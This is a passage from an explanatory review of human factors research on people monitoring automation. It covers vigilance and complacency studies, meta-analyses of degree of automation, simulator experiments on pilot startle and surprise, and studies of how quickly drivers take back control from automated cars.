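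Watchers who report fewer signals have not necessarily become worse at seeing them. If they learn that signals are rare, they may just want stronger evidence before pressing the key. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*H* is the share of signals the watcher reports, *F* is the share of ordinary events wrongly reported as signals, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose Mackworth's watchers had at first wrongly reported 5 percent of ordinary steps, an invented figure. With 84 percent of signals caught, d′ would be about 2.6. If detection fell to 74 percent and false reports fell to 2.3 percent, d′ would still be about 2.6, so the watchers would only have become more cautious. If false reports stayed at 5 percent, d′ would drop to 2.3, and the watchers would have become worse at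 telling signals from ordinary steps. An employer could make cautious watchers readier to respond by adding occasional test signals, but this would help less if their sensitivity had fallen.

### Underload and depletion

One explanation for the vigilance decrement, underload, is that people stop putting effort into such a monotonous task and begin to respond automatically. The other, depletion, is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they can recover.

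*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) compared two tasks. In the traditional task, people pressed a button when they saw a rare signal. In the other, they pressed it for every ordinary event and held back when they saw a signal. Other researchers had designed this second task to make responses mindless. Detection declined over time in both tasks, and people rated them as equally demanding and stressful. Grier and colleagues concluded that depleted attention explained the decline better than mindlessness did.

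The ratings suggest that watching is not an easy job, but they don't rule out wandering attention, because someone who keeps dragging their attention back to a dull display would also report a lot of effort. The cause matters in practice, because extra work might help a watcher who has too little to do but harm one who is depleted, while rest breaks could help in either case.

### Watching automation while doing something else

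Mackworth's watchers had only one task, but people who supervise automation usually have several. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine detected malfunctions on a set of gauges. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

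The routine's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected. For some people this stayed high, at about seven in eight, and for others it stayed low, at a little over half. For the rest it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82 percent for people whose routine varied.

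This comparison combines the good and the poor constant routines, so it shows the effect of steady reliability more than that of high reliability. People who saw the routine get better and worse had a reason to keep checking it. Applying the 33 percent to both constant groups gives a rough calculation of what this did to the combined system.

| Routine | Malfunctions the routine missed | Share of those the person also missed | Malfunctions nobody caught |
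|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 12.5% | 67% | About 8% |
| Constant, low reliability | 44% | 67% | About 29% |
| Variable | 28% | 18% | About 5% |

The third column is the conditional failure probability. The variable routine missed more than twice as many malfunctions as the better constant one, yet fewer were missed by both the routine and the person. A reliable enough routine would outperform all three without any help from the person, so this result doesn't mean that designers should make machines erratic.

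When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could therefore do the monitoring, but did it badly when other work competed for their attention. A vigilance decrement, by contrast, can develop when a person has nothing else to do.

The automation these participants watched also missed a malfunction every few minutes, far more often than most real automation fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by making the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. This was an important improvement because people generally detect failures better once they have seen one. People were more likely to miss the single failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and it was harder to detect during a complex set of tasks than a simple one.

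One remedy is to give the automated task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two versions of this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. One returned the task at a preset time, and the other did so only when the person's performance called for it. Both improved monitoring. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift, at least as a way to maintain attention.

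### Complacency as a way of dividing attention

Parasuraman and Manzey combined such findings in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They explained automation complacency by how people divide limited attention. A person with several tasks attends more to the manual ones, which visibly go wrong when neglected, and less to the automated one, which usually doesn't. Each time nothing bad happens, the person has more reason to keep dividing attention this way. On this account, complacency does not require laziness or a careless personality.

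Attention can also fail when a person looks at the right gauge but doesn't take in its reading. Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention a central role in automation bias too. This is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation, or its lack of an alert, over other available evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't report or to follow wrong advice.

According to the review, both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If so, telling a safety driver to pay attention is a weak safeguard. But these findings don't show that people have no control over where they look. The Uber driver, who looked down for a third of her trip, was doing something the company had expressly forbidden.

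Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything continuously, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some signals. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

A simple model shows why the right amount of checking can be low. Suppose faults occur at an average rate of *λ*, each stays correctable for a time *T*, and missing one costs *L*. A glance costs *c* because it takes attention from other work. If glances are at least *T* apart, each has a chance of about *λT* of finding a fault that is still correctable, so it is worth making only if:

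*λTL* > *c*

If a machine has one fault an hour and the person watching it has ten seconds to correct the fault, one glance in 360 finds a fault. A glance that loses them one point on another task is therefore worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than 360 points. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, catching a fault has to be worth more than 3,600 points, so it is sensible to check less often.

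This argument weakens the case for calling participants in the 1993 experiment complacent, since nobody had told them how many points a missed malfunction was worth. But in an aircraft or a car, *L* may be someone's life, so frequent checks by a human fallback can be worthwhile even when faults are extremely rare. The person checking, though, feels the effort of every glance and may never experience the loss. If checking rarely is rational, a company that wants more checks has to change the job, by reducing competing work or giving people longer to respond, rather than blame the watcher.

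### Does more automation make failures worse?

The experiments so far mostly compared different patterns of reliability. Systems also differ in how much of the work they do. A system may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation is higher when the system does more of these things or does them with less human involvement. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation.

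They ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
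| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine work and worsened performance after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this pattern to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence on workload was weaker. Five experiments suggested that situation awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

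The trade-off seemed much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that spanned this change, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. People who still choose the action themselves may keep a better grasp of the situation, much as Endsley and Kiris had proposed. However, the −0.90 appears to come from just two experiments, both from Manzey's research group, so it is only a promising lead.

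The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the idea that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when the automation failed. But tau measures only how consistently results move in one direction, not how much worse people became, so a safety assessor could not use −0.34 to decide whether to put a pilot's chance of failing at 6 percent or 50 percent.

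### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Eight crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, both without automation and with three degrees of automated help from a computer system. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

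The crews handled the failure no worse with more automation, and their reported workload did not change in the way predicted. Their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that results from simple tasks may not apply to complex work, and advised designers to use them cautiously.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that helped the crews kept working. A better assistant might naturally help people deal with a broken valve.
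- The test of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and the researchers gave this too little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

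The disagreement over the valve depends on what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that a definition can be too narrow as well as too broad and using three aviation events to challenge the narrow one. The 737 MAX crashes support their general point. MCAS ran as programmed on a false sensor reading, so a definition that required MCAS itself to malfunction would leave out one of the most important cases. But MCAS turned the sensor fault into a command that worked against the crew, while the nuclear operators' assistant remained useful. The experiment is therefore good evidence about automated help with a plant fault, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the help itself goes wrong.

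Repeating the valve faults was also a problem, because after the first scenario the crews had good reason to expect something similar in the next. The experiment therefore could not test their response to a rare surprise in all four scenarios. Most of the laboratory studies share this weakness.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also drew on three other studies. In a 2002 study in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when systems failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found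 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

The remaining study, from 1998, raises a more basic difficulty, which is that automation in a power plant is hard to classify. The researchers used records of the plant's controllers, protections and automatic sequences to check how experts had classified the automation in six realistic scenarios. They could justify almost any classification, depending on how they combined the records. "More automation" may mean one extra function in a laboratory task, but in a power plant hundreds of devices act at once, and the amount of automation changes with the work. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, suggesting that simple and complex systems differ in kind.

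None of six studies with professional or military participants showed that more automation significantly worsened performance after a failure. But some of the studies did not measure this, and others were very small. One had only six participants, so its lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there was none. In an experiment with 20 air traffic controllers, a conflict-detection aid helped while it worked. Controllers tended to do worse with a faulty aid than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

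The two sides disagree less than it seems. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's size in real workplaces is an open question, and the nuclear results do not show that experts are immune. The laboratory evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that a person performs equally well whatever the automation does, but not to determine what figure should replace it.

### From students to trained staff

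Other evidence from realistic work is mixed. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues) found that railway signallers' workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption. Performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. However, a disrupted timetable differs from failed automation, and signallers may need the automation most when trains are late. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload and attention as mixed.

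Students may do worse than professionals because they know less about the process and have little at stake. Licensed operators can recognise an odd reading, work in a crew and know what an accident would mean. Researchers can partly close this gap by simplifying the work, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments to develop a method for studying control-room tasks with novices. But even with simplified tasks, novices lack an operator's years of experience with the plant.

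Some of that experience could make professionals worse at watching. A student sees a machine work for an hour, while an A330 pilot may see the airspeed readings agree for an entire career. If people check less and less as long as nothing goes wrong, a short session will capture only the beginning of that decline. Experiments on students may therefore overstate the problem because students lack skill, but also understate it because they watch the machine so briefly. No experiment has measured both effects well enough to show which is larger.

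A longer experiment would give participants more time with a reliable machine, but each person could still be surprised by a first failure only once. Researchers would need about 100 people to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share who miss that failure. They can find 100 students fairly easily, but not 100 licensed crews. If four crews out of eight missed a failure, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent.

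## Simulator experiments on pilots taken by surprise

Licensed pilots are hard to recruit, but in a flight simulator researchers can give each pilot the same emergency twice, once with warning and once without, and compare the responses. They can then detect a large difference with as few as twenty pilots. The comparison matters for safety assessments that rely on test pilots, because test pilots usually know that a fault is coming.

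### Startle and surprise

Rivera, Talone and colleagues (2014), in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck*, distinguish startle from surprise by their triggers. Only startle needs a sudden, intense stimulus, and surprise can even come from something that fails to happen. In a 1985 experiment, people who knew exactly when a blank pistol would fire felt no surprise but still flinched, though less strongly.

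Startle also has after-effects that outlast the flinch. Rivera and colleagues collected these durations from laboratory studies:

| Effect of a startling stimulus | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| The reflex itself, which begins within a tenth of a second | 0.3 to 1.5 seconds |
| Slower responses on simple tasks, such as pressing a key | 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Worse performance on a continuous tracking task | Up to 10 seconds |
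| Worse mental arithmetic | 30 to 60 seconds |

In one laboratory study, a surprising event interrupted what 78 percent of participants were doing, for about a second on average. The interruption can last longer if the event is further from what the person expected.

### A model of the surprised pilot

Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, and four colleagues published a model in 2017 to explain pilots' wrong responses by how they understand the situation. Landman (2019) reprints and tests the model in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*. Its central idea is the frame, a body of connected knowledge about what kind of situation this is, how it will develop and what to do. A frame guides where pilots look and how they interpret what they see.

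The model describes an unexpected event roughly like this:

1. If the event is sudden and seems threatening, the pilot may have a startle response, which draws attention to the stimulus and raises stress.
2. If the pilot notices something that does not fit the current frame, the result is surprise. A faint sign can go unnoticed, especially if the frame makes it seem unlikely.
3. The pilot looks for an explanation. The pilot may decide that the reading was a mistake, add a detail to the frame, or replace the frame with another, which Landman calls reframing. People tend to avoid reframing because it takes effort.
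4. Stress makes reframing harder. It narrows attention to whatever seems most threatening and leaves less working memory for comparing explanations. Failing to understand the situation can then cause more stress.

Pilots can misread a situation without being startled first. In 2013, a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane at night began to climb because the crew had selected an autopilot mode by mistake. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft began to bank to the left, because the rudder was slightly off centre and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. Although nothing had startled them, the crew assumed that the autopilot was causing this too, and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

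Landman also tested whether a wrong frame can change how people read an instrument. In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, she misled non-pilots about which way the aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon. The false expectation led to misreadings and to control inputs in the wrong direction. The errors came too quickly for stress to have overwhelmed the participants, which suggests that the expectation itself was the cause.

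That evidence is important because analysts can use the model to explain accidents a little too easily. They can attribute almost any wrong response to a wrong frame, and nobody can observe the frame of a pilot who has died. In an experiment, researchers can set the pilot's expectation first and then measure its effect.

### The same emergency with and without notice

Airlines regularly test their pilots on a set of emergencies, and the pilots usually know which ones to expect. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment on how well this prepares them, published in 2013 by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. In it, 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies from their required training: a stall, an engine failure on takeoff, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). Each pilot faced these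 emergencies both as they are presented in training and in a less predictable form.

The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot when the events came unexpectedly. According to Landman's review of the study, some pilots responded exceptionally late, and they had trouble recognising the unexpected wind shear. Predictable training lets pilots practise a response without practising how to recognise when they need it.

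Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, pointed out that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised, and included such a check in their own experiment. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight unusual situations, including four stalls, in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice, in which a strong tailwind took away 75 knots of airspeed in five seconds while the trim moved the nose up.

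In the expected condition, the researchers told pilots they would stall after passing a landmark. In the surprise condition, pilots believed the stall exercises were over and a study of disorientation had begun. Just before the stall, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale displayed near the throttles, so they were looking away from the instruments. Half the pilots flew the expected condition first, and the rest flew it second.

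The researchers scored four parts of the recovery procedure that the pilots had just practised.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and far enough to end the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
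| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot did better when surprised. The share who failed to lower the nose first, which is central to recovering from a stall, rose from 20 percent with advance notice to 70 percent without it. An assessor who tested pilots only with notice would have greatly underestimated how often surprised pilots get this step wrong.

But every pilot recovered from both stalls without losing a dramatic amount of height or flying too fast. They lost about 1,700 feet on average when surprised and 1,500 when not. Pilots can therefore miss a step in a procedure far more often than they lose the aircraft, much as crews that lost their airspeed readings usually landed safely without using the correct procedure. The pilots had also practiced only briefly, and many missed steps even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues could not rule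 out that fully trained pilots would resist the effect of surprise.

Pilots took about four seconds to respond to the surprise stall and two to the expected one. Some of the extra time must have come from looking away. Distraction is common in a real cockpit, but here it makes the effect of surprise alone hard to estimate.

In a 2014 simulator study by Schroeder and colleagues, 78 percent of pilots made mistakes when recovering from an unexpected stall during an approach, although they had practised the recovery many times. The study had no expected stall for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes were due to surprise.

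### Startling events and the limits of a simulator

*The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, describes an experiment on startle. In June 2012, 18 pilots qualified on the aircraft each flew two instrument approaches in an airline simulator. According to Landman's summary, the pilots had to abandon the landing and climb away both times, but on one approach they also heard a fire alarm and a loud explosion. The noise did not change what they had to do, yet a third of them started the climb late on that approach.

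A third of 18 is only six pilots, so the true share could plausibly be from 13 to 59 percent. Still, the result shows that a startling event can delay even an action the pilot has already planned. A delay of a few seconds matters more near the ground than in cruise.

In a more recent experiment, Chen, Landman and colleagues measured both startle and surprise (*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, 2026). They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light aircraft. The events included a lightning strike, an engine failure and a display that went blank. During each flight the pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and pressed a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Afterwards they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, on scales from 1 to 5.

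Pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point in their startle rating. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots. The effect of startle was small, only about a fifth of a second between the lowest and highest ratings, though it seems to support those who see startle as the greater danger. With the ratings held equal, the engine failure, which forced pilots to work at controlling the aircraft, slowed responses by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal takeoff.

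The test also covered only the first 28 seconds after each event, and sorting numbers is a different task from working out what has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues suggested that their surprising events may have been too simple to require much reframing. For example, a pilot whose display goes blank knows at once that it has failed.

More experienced pilots slowed down less, which is a reason for caution about studies of trainees. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied how the urgency of an unexpected event affects trainees' flying, heart rate and anxiety. In the first experiment, 27 trainees flew a familiar single-engine aircraft, and the second experiment used a less familiar twin-engine one. Such work can separate the effect of urgency from that of surprise, but the size of any effect may not be the same for airline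 captains.

Pilots in a simulator know that their lives are not in danger. In the 2017 stall experiment, average surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 on a ten-point scale, but anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, and that increase could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore tested surprise without much added fear. Real fear would probably make reframing harder. On the other hand, many of these pilots flew alone or in an unfamiliar type of aircraft, while on a real flight a colleague and years of experience with the aircraft could help them.

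### Does startle explain loss-of-control accidents?

*A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016), the journal article on the explosion experiment, begins by claiming that startle has contributed to recent accidents or directly caused them. The timing makes this plausible for some accidents. In one case that Martin and colleagues discuss, the automatic throttle had reduced the engines to idle, and the captain took over but left them at idle for nine seconds. The crew could not recover from the stall. Nine seconds is within the range of startle's effects on a tracking task, but ordinary confusion could also explain so short a delay.

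Startle is a much weaker explanation when pilots misunderstand a situation for minutes, as on flight 447, because even its effect on mental arithmetic was gone after about a minute. On West Caribbean Airways flight 708, which crashed in 2005, the captain apparently mistook a stall for an engine failure and kept the nose up, despite the stall warning and although the first officer said twice that they were stalling. Landman found no sign of severe startle beforehand. If anything, the crew had seemed too calm, and had asked for a lower altitude instead of declaring an emergency.

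Martin and colleagues answer the objection about timing by arguing that a person who is startled while already in danger can go on to have a stress response, which lasts as long as the threat does. That may well happen, but then the lasting harm comes from stress, which can also build up without any startle. Calling the whole process "startle" suggests that the problem is a loud noise, but it is more useful to ask why the pilots could not find the right explanation.

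Incident reports also suggest that startle is a smaller problem than surprise. Rivera and colleagues searched two decades of voluntary reports to a US database and found 134 in which a flight crew member described being startled and 902 that mentioned surprise. Only 49 of the 134 involved a sudden, intense stimulus, and none of those 49 led to a loss of control or a similar outcome. In the other 85, the writers may have meant that they were surprised.

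These figures are biased in the opposite direction from accident reports, because a pilot who dies in a crash cannot file a voluntary report. Rivera and colleagues did not include accident reports, and only one person sorted the incidents. Even for incidents of this kind, seeing no bad outcomes in 49 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, searched two databases of accidents and incidents and found that distraction was more common than startle or surprise.

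Surprise is common, and a 2024 interview study, *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* method, describes it as often inconsequential. If most surprised crews cope, surprise alone cannot explain why a particular crew did not. The pilots' knowledge, the aircraft's displays and the time available must also matter, and these are easier to change than a reflex.

### Varied and unpredictable training

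If pilots have trouble recognising an unexpected failure, one remedy is to train them without telling them which failure is coming. Landman's thesis includes a trial of this idea with 20 airline pilots, who practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft for about half an hour.

Ten of the pilots practised each failure in a block, and the researchers told them beforehand what would happen and how to respond. The other ten practised the failures in a mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side of the failed engine. Before each new pair of runs, the researchers told this second group only that something would go wrong. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

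Both groups then flew from a different airport with a crosswind. One engine lost more than half its thrust during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The landing was the difficult part, and neither group had practised it with these failures. As the aircraft slowed, uneven thrust could roll it over faster than the controls could correct, so the pilot had to keep the speed up or use less power.

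Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Some had added power, which worsened the imbalance. This is the largest benefit in any of these trials, and it appeared in safe landings, not just in pilots' ratings of the training.

The benefit did not clearly extend to other kinds of surprise. In another test, the airspeed display gradually became inaccurate, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the fault or how well they said they understood it. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots more about uneven thrust than about handling surprise in general. As Bainbridge pointed out, training cannot prepare people for a fault that nobody has thought of, but varied practice may help pilots with new versions of a familiar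 one.

### Routines for pausing and reassessing

Another remedy is a short routine that pilots can use after any unexpected event. They first calm down and look at the whole situation, and only then try to explain it, so the routine should work even for an unfamiliar fault.

EASA funded a study of how training could reduce the effects of startle and surprise, including hasty decisions and instinctive actions that replace well-learned procedures. Field and colleagues (2018) tested a routine called Unload-Roll-Power, which later became Reset-Observe-Confirm. Pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average, and they called out more observations in a simulator scenario. But their task was to carry out the routine properly, so the trial did not show whether it led to better decisions. HindSight, an aviation safety magazine, still cites this study and a later one as evidence that such methods can improve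 decisions.

The later study does support that claim, with an important qualification. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a routine called COOL:

- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit up and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
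- **Outline:** suggest what the problem might be.
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out.

Another 12 pilots learned about startle and surprise but not the COOL routine. All 24 then flew four scenarios alone, including one in which cargo broke loose on takeoff and forced the nose up. The pilots who had learned COOL made significantly better decisions, such as setting the flaps to keep the aircraft controllable, but their immediate responses were significantly worse. The researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first, yet some began the routine before dealing with the immediate danger.

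*Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler routine meant to prevent this. The routine, "Aviate, Breathe, Check", puts control of the aircraft before the deep breath. Thirteen airline pilots learned it and 12 did not. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, stress or mental effort. However, performance was measured by a single decision about the flaps, and with groups this small the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

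Pilots seemed to find ABC easier to use. After the cargo shift, they rated it more useful than an earlier group had rated COOL, although the two groups originally used scales of different lengths. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, a thesis on the same experiment, reports that after a sudden upset, more pilots applied ABC than had applied COOL. Ease of use matters, but it does not show that a routine makes a flight safer.

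Whether pilots use a routine depends partly on how they learn it. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2019), Landman, Groen and colleagues followed 38 pilots through an airline's regular simulator training. The pilots had watched a video about a silent routine, in which they slowly turned their heads from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Only seven of the 38 used it in the scenario that followed. Pilots in the COOL trial, who had practised with feedback and had the steps on a note in front of them, used the full routine 90 percent of the time. According to Halldale's *First Look*, airline pilots who used another routine, called Reset, tended to leave out the steps for relaxing their muscles and moving back from the controls, and several found the routine too long.

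Vlaskamp (2026) notes that major airlines had introduced techniques of this kind by 2026. Landman had recommended first testing the promising methods in ordinary airline training, then checking records from real flights to see whether the methods helped. The trials of varied practice, COOL and ABC all tested pilots on the same day they trained them, but an airline pilot may need the skill years later, on a flight where nothing has gone wrong for hours.

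## Experiments on drivers asked to take back control

Airline pilots train for emergencies and usually have a colleague beside them, but a driver whose car hands back control may have neither advantage. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how drivers take back control, nearly all of them in simulators. Most measured takeover time, which is the time from the request or hazard to the driver's first action on the controls.

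### The steps of a takeover

A driver who has been reading must notice the request, look up, put the book down and take hold of the wheel. The driver must then work out what the traffic is doing, choose between braking and steering, and carry out the manoeuvre well. Drivers usually have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel well before they are ready to manoeuvre well.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed some of these steps on a Swedish test track. The 33 drivers believed the car was driving itself, but a person hidden in the back was controlling it with a second steering wheel. The drivers could read or use a phone until a tone and a message signalled that the autopilot was ending. To take over, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel. The request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

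| Average time after the request | Request 9 seconds ahead | Request 18 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the dashboard display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road and staying there until the obstacle | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Drivers were therefore in control of the car for a second or more, and sometimes much longer, before their eyes settled on the road. On public roads, Pipkorn (2022) found in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over. Some of their glances elsewhere may have been useful, such as mirror checks. But a takeover time of four or five seconds shows only when manual driving began, and the driver may not yet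 have understood the scene.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. In a moving BMW simulator, 32 employees rode at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automated system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing crashed vehicles in the lane. At that moment a tone signalled the driver to take over, five or seven seconds before the car would reach them. Another group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

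Drivers with five seconds began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average, and those with seven began after 3.1. They used about half of the extra time before acting and had the other half for the manoeuvre. If a car is travelling at speed *v* and the driver starts braking *t* seconds into a warning of *B* seconds, the steady deceleration needed to stop just short of the obstacle is:

*a* = *v* / 2(*B* − *t*)

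At the two groups' average braking times, the deceleration works out to 5.7 and 4.3 metres per second squared. The group that took longer to brake had the easier stop, so a short takeover time can indicate an emergency rather than a good response.

The five-second group drove worse in several ways. Three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The middle lane happened to be empty, so the missed checks did not cause a collision.

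Gold and colleagues also measured peak acceleration, which combines braking and steering and shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip. Among drivers with five seconds, it averaged 6.8 metres per second squared after automated driving and 2.9 after manual driving. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8. After automated driving, the difference between the two warning times could easily have been due to chance.

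Lost time does not seem to explain the whole difference between drivers taking back control and manual drivers. Excluding one who moved before the hazard appeared, manual drivers in the five-second condition acted after about 1.2 seconds, which left them 3.8 seconds. The automated group with the longer warning had almost the same time left, 3.9 seconds, but the manual drivers' manoeuvres were much gentler. The manual drivers already knew what was around them, while the automated group had to find out. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only five manual drivers were in the five-second condition.

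### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Cars will also hand back control in routine situations, such as a planned motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over with no time pressure, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The drivers took much longer than those in studies of urgent takeovers. Reading slowed them further, and their times varied more from driver to driver.

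According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), requests in this study came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers therefore knew another would come soon, which probably made them respond faster than someone an hour into a journey. Stanton advised designing for the full range of response times instead of the average.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal curve describes fairly well. In an invented example with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, one driver in 100 takes longer than 8 seconds, and about one in 370 takes longer than 10. A system that allowed only the average time would give roughly four drivers in ten too little time to take over.

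Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The mean takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment to isolate each factor's effect.

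| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

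The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggested that takeover time often depends on motivation as much as ability. Drivers with time to spare adjust their seat and check their mirrors before taking over.

The large effect of holding a device seems to come mostly from having to move the arms from the phone or tablet to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. One of the slowest drivers on the Swedish track had a phone, a notebook and both feet up on the seat. Zhang and colleagues recommended banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

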